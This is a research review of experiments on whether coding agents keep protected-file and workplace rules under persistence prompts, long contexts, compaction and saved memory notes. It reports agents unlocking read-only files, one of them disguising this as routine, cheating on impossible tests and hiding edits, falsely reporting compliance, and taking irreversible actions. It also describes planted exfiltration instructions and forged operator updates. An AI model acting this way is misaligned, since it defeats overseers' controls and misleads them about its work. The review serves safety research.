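The interval is this wide because the experiment hardly varied conversation length. Every run under pressure had six turns, and the regression compares each model only with itself, so most of the variation in tokens came from how wordy a model happened to be in a given run. A related regression on the adherence score also suggested lower adherence in longer conversations, but it too was inconclusive. Testing the effect of length would require conversations that differ in length by design, say by a factor of ten.

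### Harmless turns between two conflicting instructions

Kariyappa and Suh deliberately varied length, raising the number of harmless exchanges between the two conflicting instructions from none to eight. At each distance, they tested 541 conflicts over formatting rules and 1,860 over safety instructions, such as keeping an access code secret. The added text contained no arguments and the contradiction stayed the same, so the design isolates the effect of distance far better than a run of twelve coding tasks does.

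The effect of distance differed between models. Gemma-4-31B-IT broke relatively few of the formatting rules, but as the distance grew, a larger share of its violations came from overlooking the system instruction. It followed the safety instructions reliably at every distance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke safety instructions somewhat more often as the distance grew, mostly by reasoning correctly and then writing an answer that violated the instruction. Many of its failures were refusals that quoted the phrase it was supposed to protect.

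The interaction formula would need a condition in which the user's message agrees with the system prompt, and the main experiment has none. A side test partly fills this gap for one model. With eight inserted exchanges and no conflict, Gemma followed the formatting rules in 96.1% of cases, so at that length it could still find and follow a rule that nothing contradicted.

Because models often recognized a conflict when someone asked them about it directly, Kariyappa and Suh had them check themselves. They built two versions of this check:

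- A parallel check runs while the model is writing its answer. A second copy of the model reads the same context and looks only for a conflict between the latest message and earlier instructions. If it finds one, the software discards the answer, adds a warning and starts again.
- A review after the draft looks for violations in the answer itself and has the model rewrite it if necessary.

The better of the two checks for each model cut failures on the formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. A fixed reminder to obey the higher-ranked instruction also helped substantially on these rules, but it sometimes made Claude Sonnet 4.6 worse on safety.

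On requests that contained no conflict, the parallel check increased the median response time by 17%, and the review increased it by 48%. Both rarely raised false alarms with Gemma, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the parallel check raised them on 12.2% of harmless formatting requests, and the review did so on 20.8% of harmless safety requests. False alarms at these rates would frequently interrupt a coding agent that reads hundreds of files.

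They also work less well against an attacker who adapts. In another test, an attacking model could rewrite its message up to eight times after seeing how the target had responded. For GPT-5.3, the parallel check reduced successful attacks by only 45%, and the review reduced them by only 30%. The parallel check had detected the conflict in almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, so these attacks worked despite the warning.

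A coding agent could use the same idea by asking, before each write, whether the edit conflicts with any standing instruction. The parallel check as tested would suit this poorly because it examines only the latest message, and an agent may read the comment about the freeze forty steps before it edits limits.yaml. Reviewing the proposed edit would work better, and for a rule as simple as a list of forbidden paths, a script could do it without a model.

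### The same rule from the user or from a document

Coding agents also face pressure without any argument, when the harness keeps telling them to finish. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measures how this affects rule-keeping and whether the rule's source matters. It simulates seven fictional organizations with staff, internal documents, chat and work tools, and includes 97 scenarios in which an agent can't complete its task without breaking a rule. In one, the agent has to pay out a research grant that needs two signatures but has only one.

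In one version of each scenario, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. In another, the user states it in the request. Nobody is available to approve anything, so the agent must either finish only part of the work and report back, or break the rule. A program checks the tools' logs and the final state of the server to determine which happened.

The researchers ran every task that had a rule, both with and without what they call persistence. In the persistent runs, the default system prompt contained instructions to keep working, and the request ended with a sentence about seeing the task through. If the agent stopped early, the harness sent it back to work up to six times, with messages labeled as automatic and not from the user. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent broke the rule, averaged over 12 open models.

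| Where the rule was | Without persistence | With persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Persistence raised the violation rate by 3.8 points when the user had stated the rule and by 11.4 points when the rule was in a document, an interaction of 7.6 points. The interaction reverses on the odds scale, where persistence multiplied the odds of a violation by about 1.9 for the user's rules and 1.6 for the documents' rules. The source of the rule mattered much more than persistence on either scale.

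The agents almost always knew the rule. In 98.3% of the document violations under persistence, the text of the rule had appeared in the context before the agent first used a work tool. A judge model read a sample of these runs and found that in 87 of 98 the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The agent usually gave the user's goal as its reason for breaking the rule.

In the grant scenario, Gemma 4 12B first tried to sign as an authorized person, and the tool rejected this. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second automatic message, it considered an exception procedure, noted that the procedure was only for payments the bank had returned, and used it anyway. When the user had stated the same rule, the model kept to it through all six messages.

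Results varied widely among models. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to rank instructions by source, and it did comparatively well in the conflicts that Laddha and colleagues tested. That training may explain its high rate here, because a model that ranks the user above tool results may put the user's request to finish ahead of a rule it found in a document. When the user stated the rule, gpt-oss-120b broke it in only 15.5% of persistent runs.

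For a team with a protected file, this result favors putting the rule in the user or system messages, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md, over leaving it in a document that the agent has to open. However, the user's version also named the items the rule covered, while in the other version the agent had to infer them from the tools. Some of the gap may come from that extra clarity, or from the rule being right beside the task, which a line among dozens in CLAUDE.md is not.

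### How long the persistent runs really were

Persistent runs are weak evidence about long contexts, because the average context per call was only about 23,000 tokens in a typical persistent run, compared with 14,000 in a typical run without persistence. The median number of input tokens per run was much higher, at 934,000 with persistence and 255,000 without, but this figure counts the context again every time the agent calls the model. The per-call averages are rough, since they come from dividing these medians by the median number of calls (40 and 18), but the transcript sizes of 169 and 74 kilobytes point to the same range.

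The order of events is also evidence against length as the main cause. In half of the 439 task pairs where the agent broke the rule only with persistence, a violation occurred before the harness had sent any message, so the instructions to finish, which were present from the start, were enough. The instruction to keep going caused the violations, while an extra turn by itself had little effect. When the researchers had the harness send only the automatic label, with no request to continue, it made no significant difference in 23 of 24 combinations of model and rule position.

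Lee and colleagues also classified the agents' final reports in the runs judged to be violations. In 12 of 20 cases, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied, as did GLM 5.3 Flash in 2 of 10. A developer who relies on the agent's final report to learn whether it touched limits.yaml could easily be misled.

### The combination nobody has published

No published experiment seems to test a protected-file rule against a counter-argument at several context lengths. A model developer may have run such a test internally or described one in a system card, the document about a model's abilities and risks that often accompanies its release.

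Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, came fairly close to this kind of experiment. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenCode worked through three-step tasks in small repositories, with or without a 278-word rules file. One hypothesis was that the rules' influence would fade, so the agents' code would contain more problems at the third step than at the first. Automatic checkers flagged 2.18 more problems per 100 added lines at the third step (interval −0.08 to 4.96). But Dhuri read the 31 flagged passages and found that all were false alarms, so the rise probably reflects the checkers' errors more than the agents' behavior. Dhuri planned but did not run a version that repeated the rules at every step.

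In some repositories, text the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send an access token to a particular address. A filter blocked two such requests in the runs without the rules file and one in the runs with it, a difference too small to be meaningful with 15 runs per condition.

The experiments that combined pressure with growing context fall short of the full design in different ways:

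| Study | Rule | Pressure against it | Did length vary separately from pressure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | A trading goal | Emails and news | Yes, but the added text modeled the wrong behavior |
| Saebo and colleagues | A coding rule in AGENTS.md | Code comments | No, comments accumulated with the tasks |
| Kruthof | Limits on a research proposal | Requests for improvement | No, the number of turns was fixed |
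| Kariyappa and Suh | Formatting and secrecy | A contradicting user message | Yes, up to eight short exchanges |
| Lee and colleagues | Workplace rules | Instructions to finish | No, persistence caused the extra length |

The trading experiment comes closest to a crossed design, but its models date from 2024, and Arike and colleagues advise against using it to compare future models because it is too easy for strong agents. The coding experiment has the most realistic rule and arguments. Adding clean tasks before the first hostile comment and replacing the value conflict with a frozen file would make it the missing test, without a new harness.

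## Experiments on locked and protected files in coding agents

In several experiments, the agent is forbidden to change a file, so these experiments are closer to the limits.yaml case than tests with trading goals or research budgets are. They vary what the agent reads about the file or whether it can write to it. Hardly any vary context length, and none adds arguments against the rule, which Saebo and colleagues did using code comments.

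### A lock that nobody explained

To observe agents in realistic projects without access to a company's private logs, Lim and Neo drew 100 Claude Code sessions, spanning 41 repositories, from SWE-Chat, a public collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. A language model picked a natural place to cut each session. The model under test received the history up to that point as if it were its own and continued from there.

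DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote both the developer's next messages and the results of the agent's commands, so no real files were involved. In one scenario, the simulated developer discussed a new feature that required changing a particular file, then asked the agent to build it. When the agent tried to write to the file, it got a read-only error. The scenario gave no reason for the lock.

A judge model marked each run in which the agent did anything to make the file writable or to write the same content by another route. This happened in 87 to 94 of each model's 100 runs. GPT-5.6 Terra had the highest count, ahead of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the order means little because the 95% intervals for 87 (79% to 92%) and 94 (88% to 97%) overlap. Lim and Neo took the idea for the experiment from an earlier test with locked files, in which three other coding agents also got past the lock in most runs.

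These numbers may have an innocent explanation. A read-only error can mean that someone wants to protect the file, or that a tool set the wrong permissions when it copied the project, a problem developers often fix. The simulated developer had also just asked for a feature that required changing this file, which an agent could reasonably take as permission.

Terra's most serious run does not fit that reading well. The model recognized that the lock was a deliberate protection, removed it anyway and kept working for about sixty more messages. It never asked the developer about the lock or restored it. It logged each step as a routine permission repair, so a developer skimming the log would probably not have noticed that a safeguard was gone.

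### The same lock with a written rule

Lim and Neo then continued the same 100 sessions with added project instructions that prohibited editing read-only files or changing their permissions. The instructions were formatted the way Claude Code passes on CLAUDE.md. With them, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro got past the lock in none of 100 runs, and Kimi K3 did so in 13.

For the first two models, the upper limit on the true rate is 3.7%, so one written rule lowered it by at least 80 percentage points. The models were evidently able to respect a lock, but without the rule they mostly didn't treat it as a boundary, which suggests that a lock alone does little to deter these agents. A team that locks a file should also write down that the lock is intentional.

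Kimi K3's 13 runs are harder to excuse because the rule removed the ambiguity. In one, the model described the rule as "a hard constraint from the project" and then reasoned that it needed to work around it. In another, it tried to unlock the file, then reread the rule, left the file untouched and put the change in a file it was allowed to edit. A score based only on the final files would have missed the unlock attempt and counted the second run as obedient.

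A second judge rated, from 1 to 10, how far each run went beyond what the developer had authorized. With the rule in place, Terra's average fell from 1.75 to 1.15 and DeepSeek's from 1.79 to 1.26. Kimi's rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89, although Kimi got past the lock far less often. Presumably the judge treated the remaining violations as worse because they now broke an explicit rule.

Every run had a lock, so the design leaves out the condition closest to the limits.yaml case, a written rule with no lock behind it. The refused write may have reminded the agent of the rule just before it decided what to do, as seems to have happened when Kimi reread the rule. An agent that can write to limits.yaml freely gets no such reminder, which might matter a great deal if the rule is 300,000 tokens back.

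Lim and Neo did not vary session length. The original sessions had a median of eight turns, and the simulated developer added at most three exchanges, so the experiment can't show whether the rule would have held as well late in a long session. No one in the scenario claimed that the rule had lapsed, and the only pressure against it was the request for the feature.

The other weaknesses seem less serious. Claude models wrote the history but the tested models were not Claude, so they may have noticed that somebody else had written "their" earlier messages. DeepSeek V4 Flash both simulated the developer and judged the runs, and one of the three models it judged was also from DeepSeek. But a person who checked ten runs from the lock scenario could decide eight of them from the transcript, and agreed with the judge on all eight. Evaluation awareness seems to have been rare. A scan of all 900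 runs in the main experiment found five in which the model may have suspected a test, though three were in the lock scenario. In one run, Kimi wondered whether the lock belonged to a test or a sandbox.

### Tests that the agent may not edit

Coding agents probably encounter test files more often than any other protected files. When a test fails, changing the test can be quicker than fixing the code, so developers often forbid it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents cheat in this situation, using a score that needs no judge. Its tasks come from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (single functions) and SWE-bench (bug fixes in real repositories), with tests that a language model altered to contradict the written specification. One-off tasks have one wrong expected value, and conflicting tasks have an added check that contradicts an existing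 one.

The agents were supposed to follow the specification and leave the tests alone. No correct solution can pass the altered tests, so the cheating rate is the share of tasks the agent passes. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones and only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks.

Cheating here includes more than breaking the rule about the test file. Editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of those tasks, so it broke the file rule on very roughly 40% of them. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote code that passed the faulty test without meeting the specification.

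Zhong and colleagues also tried four versions of the prompt on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four ended with the same capitalized ban on modifying the tests. The loosest version also asked the agent to pass all tests. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test, and not to write code just to satisfy that test. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from as high as 92% to 1%, and o3's from over 85% to 33%. The ban was the same each time, so the difference came from what the prompt said about handling a bad test.

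This result is weaker evidence about protected files. The agents had no tools in these runs, so presumably they couldn't have edited the test file, and the 92% consists of other kinds of cheating. On SWE-bench, where they did have tools, a looser prompt made much less difference, raising GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 66% and Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Letting agents flag the task for a human and end the run worked better for some models. It cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. The equivalent for the limits.yaml rule would be a second sentence such as "If a fix needs this file, stop and tell us."

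Zhong and colleagues also restricted access to the tests. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but made the agents worse at the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and reduced cheating, especially for Opus 4.1, which had relied on editing the tests. Agents still cheated in other ways. In the read-only condition, the researchers restored the original tests before scoring, so agents gained nothing by editing them. The result therefore shows how much cheating such a lock prevents, but not how many agents tried to edit the tests.

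The alterations broke some of the test files, for example so that they no longer compiled. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the same benchmark, left out 54 of the 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of the 348 conflicting ones for this reason. An agent that repairs a broken file is still disobeying the instruction, but it has a better excuse than one that changes a test to hide a failure. The original rates on SWE-bench may therefore include some well-meant repairs.

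### Newer models on impossible tasks

The newest Claude models do much better on impossible tasks, though not in every study. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave several models 20 such tasks in six variants each, with three levels of pressure, and told every agent not to modify the test file. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 combined runs, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of its 120 runs but never modified the test file.

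GPT-5.6 followed the wording of the rule but made the tests useless as a check, which is presumably what the rule was meant to protect. The same could happen with the freeze on limits.yaml. Raising the upload limit somewhere else would be fine if the team froze the file to avoid merge conflicts during a release, but it would defeat the freeze if the team froze the file because the servers can't handle larger uploads. The agent can't tell which reason applies from the line "Do not edit config/limits.yaml" alone.

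*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) found more cheating by Sonnet 5.5, one of the same models. On altered LiveCodeBench tasks, Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 180 runs, compared with 5 of 180 for Opus 5.5 and 2 of 120 for Haiku 5.5. The two studies used different setups, and Sonnet 5.5 was sensitive to small differences in the prompt. On the same 60 tasks, it cheated 22 times with the basic prompt, 6 times when the prompt also said "This session is recorded." and once when it said "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." Neither added sentence measurably reduced the number of unaltered tasks it solved.

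Ghosh also kept a signed log of every command in a place the agent could not reach and, in the later runs, checked the files after each command. In three runs, the log showed that Sonnet 5.5 changed the test file, ran the tests and then restored the file, leaving no trace in the final files. These are actual examples of the kind of edit that comparing limits.yaml only before and after a run would miss.

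An edit does less damage if the developer is told about it. In a pilot for the same project, Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, toy repositories with one contradictory test and ran each of three prompts 12 times. When the prompt did not forbid editing the tests, the model edited the contradictory test in 9 of the 12 runs, submitted the task as done and said in its report that it had changed the test. When the prompt forbade such edits and added "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported failure in all 12 runs. When the prompt kept the ban but dropped that sentence, the model reported failure in eight runs and submitted the task as done while disclosing the problem in the other four.

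The model hid nothing in any of the 36 runs, but it is very small and the contradictions were easy to see. The larger Claude models admitted all 55 of their cheats in the first main study when Ghosh asked for a final report, but Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned none of their 52 cheats when they weren't asked. A developer who wants to know whether an agent followed a file rule should ask it directly. It is probably worth checking the answer against the command log too, since Lee and colleagues collected false reports.

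Memories of earlier work can also lead agents to make more forbidden edits. *The Memory Trap* (2026) ran the same ImpossibleBench tasks with and without memories of earlier, harmless sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 modified the tests in 21% of sessions without the memories and 68% with them, while Claude Fable 5's rate rose only from 11% to 14%. Memories change both the length and the content of the context, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

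### Files that nobody mentioned

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents edit files they have no reason to touch. Its benchmark has about 7,400 tasks, most of them built from 115 real repositories, and no task includes a rule protecting a particular file. Two of its measures are the share of runs in which the agent changed an existing file without being asked and the share in which it deleted one without being asked.

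Across ten combinations of agent and model, agents changed an unrelated file in at most 3.2% of runs when the task asked for new code. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in 1.0%. Rates were much higher in tasks about moving or deleting files. OpenHands, an open-source agent, changed unrelated files in 21.5% of runs with Qwen-Coder-30B, and another agent, smolagents, made unrequested deletions in 24% of runs with GPT-5. Some of those deletions were probably wrong guesses, since one type of task asks the agent to find and remove the file that doesn't belong in a folder.

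Agents were much less careful within the file they were working on. With GPT-5, OpenHands changed an unrelated file in 0.5% of code-writing runs, but it altered the function's description, which it was supposed to leave unchanged, in 59.3%. If this holds more widely, a rule that protects a whole file should be easier to follow than one that protects a few lines inside a file the agent has to edit. The low rates for unrelated files don't apply to limits.yaml, because the agent has a strong reason to edit that file.

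Do and colleagues conclude that better prompts could not fix these failures, because the agents know what to do but misuse their tools. Their remedy, a kit of written guidelines and special tools, reduced misbehavior by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands. Since the kit includes both, this result doesn't show that guidelines alone would fail. For locked files, at least, Lim and Neo's CLAUDE.md rule worked very well in two of three models.

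Lim and Neo also tested for unrequested edits in a scenario where the developer only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow. Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A person who checked ten of the verdicts disagreed with three, and in all three the agent had edited only comments or documentation. A stricter definition of a harmful edit would therefore give lower rates.

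### A written statement of what the user allows

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether telling agents the limits of their task changes what they do. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder that contains temporary files, project notes and the only copy of some production passwords. The agent can finish the task without touching anything important, and a program checks whether it did anything out of scope.

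For each of 76 scenarios, the researchers wrote two prompts that were identical except that one included a block headed "Scope of consent", which stated what the user had authorized. They ran both prompts in Claude Code with three models and approval prompts switched off. The table gives the share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action.

| Model in Claude Code | With the block | Without the block |
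|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

With GLM-4.6, the outcome differed between the two prompts in 13 scenarios, and in all 13 the agent overstepped only without the block. If the block had no effect, each of these would be a coin flip, and the chance of a result this lopsided in either direction would be

2 × (1/2)¹³ ≈ 0.0002.

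Qu and colleagues present this mainly as a warning to people who build benchmarks. If the prompt spells out the boundary, the test measures whether an agent follows a written statement rather than whether it can work out the boundary for itself. Research on protected-file rules is concerned with whether agents follow written statements, so the result is encouraging. But the block was part of the request itself, which makes it much easier to follow than one line among 38 in CLAUDE.md.

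The effect was much smaller in their full benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the prompt style, the number of files and other features. GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of runs with no stated boundary, 12.2% with a hint in the README and 11.8% with an explicit statement. Chance could easily produce a difference of 2.6 points. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two results to the first set of scenarios, which they had picked by hand and which was probably more sensitive to the wording. Results on that set also varied between runs. MiniMax-M2.7's rate without the block was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another. The 17 points are best read as the most that such a statement is likely to achieve.

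The harness mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which tends to ask before it continues. Human reviewers agreed with only 19 of the 25 violations they checked, so the automatic scorer overcounts somewhat, but not enough to explain the gap.

OpenHands still had some bad failures. In one run with GLM-4.6, the scenario stated explicitly what was out of scope, but the agent deleted a folder containing a README marked "do not delete" and a database file the project needed for compliance. It justified this as cleaning up temporary leftovers.

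### Locks that change while the agent works

In all of these tests, the same files stay protected throughout the session. Real freezes begin and end, so an agent may have to work out from its history which files are protected now. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, built a miniature file system to study this. An agent sees three log files and a report, learns at the start which of them are locked, and has to archive every unlocked log without touching a locked file. It issues one command per turn.

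After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches a random file between locked and unlocked. An announcement names the file but doesn't include its new state, which can always be worked out from the history. The rule never changes, and nobody argues against it. Attempts to move or delete a locked file fail, so the attempt counts as the violation. The violation rate is the share of move and delete commands that targeted a locked file, counting only commands aimed at files still in the log folder.

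The researchers ran two small open models, each with and without written reasoning before each command. The table gives the violation rates for Qwen3-8B in percent.

| Reasoning before each command | 8 turns, 3 lock changes | 16 turns, 7 lock changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8 | 28.5 |
| Written, then removed from the context | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| Written and kept in the context | 1.4 | 1.7 |

The other model, Qwen3.5-9B, had a violation rate of 15.2% without reasoning and 3.4% to 4.8% with it in the eight-turn version. In the main runs, neither model broke the rule before the first lock change. After that, agents without reasoning broke it more and more often, while the rate stayed low for agents that reasoned. The lack of early violations is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first change came after only two commands, when the agent had probably tried to move very few files.

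The agents rarely failed because they had lost track of changes to a file's status. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 112 attempts on locked log files, and in 106 of them the file's last stated status was "locked" and nothing had changed it since. When the researchers asked the model about the status of files like these, it answered almost perfectly. The model could find a file's status and still not use it when choosing a command. Kruthof's models similarly broke constraints they could restate.

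Mouseli and Moayedi also tested Qwen3-8B at 400 saved decision points, giving it an accurate table of every file's status just before it chose a command. The share of attempted moves that were violations fell only from 49% to 32%, and the number of violations rose from 21 to 32 because the model tried to move more files. When the model wrote its own reasoning instead, the rate was 6%. Printing a list of frozen files before each command might therefore help less than having the agent reason about whether the command is allowed.

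The sixteen-turn runs had higher violation rates, and most of the increase came in the later turns. This is one of the few experiments on locked files that varied session length, but the number of lock changes rose with it, so either could have caused the increase. The histories are also far shorter than a coding session, and both models are small.

An agent's earlier notes could lead to more errors after a lock changed. In 75 cases, Qwen3-8B's last note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then an announcement reported a change that locked it. Without fresh reasoning, the model tried to move the newly locked file in 10 cases when its notes were missing from the context and in 31 when they were there. With both its notes and fresh reasoning, it still tried in 21. All 21 involved files whose lock had also changed earlier in the session, so the model may have confused the new announcement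 with an old one. Numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event cut these errors from 26 to 13 in a new set of runs. A team that freezes and unfreezes files could similarly date each change, so that an agent reading "limits.yaml freeze ended" can check whether a later freeze has replaced it.

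## Experiments on summaries, saved notes and earlier decisions

The agents in Mouseli and Moayedi's file system could still read every lock announcement when they chose a command. Late in a coding session, an agent may no longer have the rule in its context because the harness has replaced that part of the history with a summary. Long projects also produce notes that agents load in later sessions, and a record of the agent's earlier decisions. Both can make an agent less likely to follow a rule that is still in its context.

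### How a summary loses a rule

Compaction usually begins when the history reaches a set share of the model's maximum context. The harness asks a model to summarize the older turns, then replaces those turns with the summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Context Compaction* that such summaries focus on continuing the task, so they concentrate on the goal, the state of the work and the next steps. These categories don't include a ban on editing a file.

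Suppose the developer typed the freeze into the conversation instead of CLAUDE.md: "Leave config/limits.yaml alone until I tell you." Forty steps later, the harness compacts the history to this invented summary:

> Goal: make uploads over 25 MB work. Cause: the upload module reads its limit from config/limits.yaml, which is set to 25. A new test reproduces the failure. Next: fix the limit and rerun the tests.

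Every sentence is accurate, and the agent can continue its work. The next step leads to the frozen file, and no instruction in the agent's context forbids editing it.

Wang and colleagues reproduced this with an email inbox. They told an agent running gpt-oss-120b to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The harness compacted the session once it passed 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions. Agents deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The 100 sessions came from 20 random seeds with five continuation messages each, so these rates are less precise than they would be from 100 independent sessions.

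Summaries lost rules in other settings too. In tests with planted rules, summaries kept 17% of the rules on average. Of 126 real instructions from GitHub issues that coding agents had worked on, no method kept more than 28.6%. Results varied widely with the summarizer and the history. GPT-5.4 mini kept between 6.7% and 98% of the planted rules, depending on the kind of session.

### What happens after the rule is gone

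In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the resulting violations across seven models and nine invented workplace tasks. Each run begins with a rule, continues with harmless work, and ends with a request that the rule forbids. In one task the agent may email only addresses inside the company, and the user later asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's final tool call.

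With the full rule in context, no model broke it in 189 runs. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30% overall: 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and zero for GLM-5.1. When Chen left the rule out from the start, the rate was 47%, so agents often declined the request even without a rule. DeepSeek's rate was higher after compaction (59%) than with no rule at all (37%), and Chen suggests that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it. But the difference is between 16 of 27 runs and 10 of 27, which chance could easily explain.

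The evidence that the missing rule causes the violations is much stronger. A judge model checked which summaries still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 runs where the summary still contained it and in 38% of the 315 where it did not. The 315 include runs with planted text meant to push the rule out. Chen also edited the summaries for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary lacked it, and in none when Chen restored the rule to the same summary.

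Ying and colleagues found the same with five models, one of which Chen had also tested. There were no violations in 100 runs with the full history, none in 100 runs with a summary that included the restrictions, and 87 in 100 runs with a summary that omitted them. In one scenario, the summary included the goal of restoring a service and the option of rolling back a release, but not the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. Agents rolled the release back in all 25 runs. The researchers removed the restrictions on purpose, so the experiment measured the effect of a bad summary, not how often real harnesses produce one.

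### Which summaries and which rules

The method of shortening the history matters a great deal. Chen compared four:

| Method | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Keep only the most recent turns | 38% |
| Summarize in a hierarchy | 36% |
| Have a language model write one summary | 26% |
| Keep the oldest and the most recent turns | 0% |

The last method did so well because the rule was in the oldest turn. It would presumably lose a freeze that the developer announced two hours into the session.

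The violation rate rose from zero with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. This could happen even if later summaries were no worse than the first. If each round caused about 32% of the runs still following the rule to fail, the total after four would be 1 − 0.68⁴, or about 79%. As Chen cut the space for the summary from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that still contained the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%.

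Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives violation rates in percent, with 15 runs per cell.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM had seemed immune to the problem, but it broke the rule in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's summary. Chen goes slightly too far in concluding that the summarizer, not the agent, drives the failure. Averaged across the table, the violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model wrote the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acted. The summarizer matters more, but Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek when both worked from the same DeepSeek summaries.

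The effect also depended on the kind of rule. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organization, such as a $100 spending limit or a ban on emails in languages other than English. It raised them by 6 points for safety norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not deleting a production database. A freeze on limits.yaml is the first kind, since a model would not infer it without being told.

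### Pinning the rule

Chen's proposed remedy is pinning, in which the harness keeps the rule outside the text it summarizes and reinserts it word for word after every compaction. In the main experiment, this brought violations back to zero in all seven models while adding about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents overcautious. They completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the history.

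Claude Code does something similar when it reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md after compaction. In Chen's tests, compaction did not increase violations of rules in the system message, which the harness left intact, but it raised violations by 50 points for rules in a user message, 45 for rules in saved memory and 33 for rules in a tool result. The reload is important because CLAUDE.md arrives as a user message, where compaction raised violations most.

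Rules typed into the conversation need extra protection. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and copy any standing rule to a separate list, which the harness attached to the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of planted rules. Compliance on a two-option question, where chance is 50%, rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Restating a rule late is less reliable. In the inbox experiment, a reminder in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In at least one session, the summary had wrongly described the task as deleting promotional mail, which may have weakened the reminder.

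Chen also tested whether agents follow pinned rules when the context argues against them, with 60 runs per condition. In one condition, a notice in a tool result claimed that the policy no longer applied, and the harness then summarized the notice along with everything else. Agents broke the pinned rule in 2% of these runs. They broke it in 17% of runs when a fake operator update in the recent, unsummarized part of the context claimed to supersede pinned policies. Labeling the rule as one that no conversation or tool content could override reduced this to 10%, a difference of about four runs. Chen argues that text alone can't solve this problem, because a model can't reliably distinguish a real operator's message from a forged one when both arrive in the same stream.

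The comment about the limits.yaml freeze falls between these two attacks. The agent reads it shortly before the edit, as with the forged update, but it isn't presented as coming from anyone in charge.

### Notes that widen a permission

Some harnesses let agents save notes for later sessions. *The Memory Trap* examines what happens when such a note records an exception. In its main experiment, a user asked an agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting old benchmark results. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "Go ahead, no need to check with me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note about the user.

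The researchers then loaded the note into a new session with a far riskier task. The system prompt told the agent to be careful with irreversible actions and check with the user when warranted. For comparison, other runs had either no memory or a transcript of the earlier session instead of the note. The table shows the percentage of runs, across 100 risky coding scenarios, in which the agent took an irreversible action without the necessary check.

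| Model | No memory | Transcript | Own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6 | 33 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.4 | 11 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.5 | 9 | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 14 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 5 |

In one example, Sonnet 4.6 wrote a note after a deletion saying that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." The next task was to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified external account. The agent raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, and applied the configuration in all ten runs with it.

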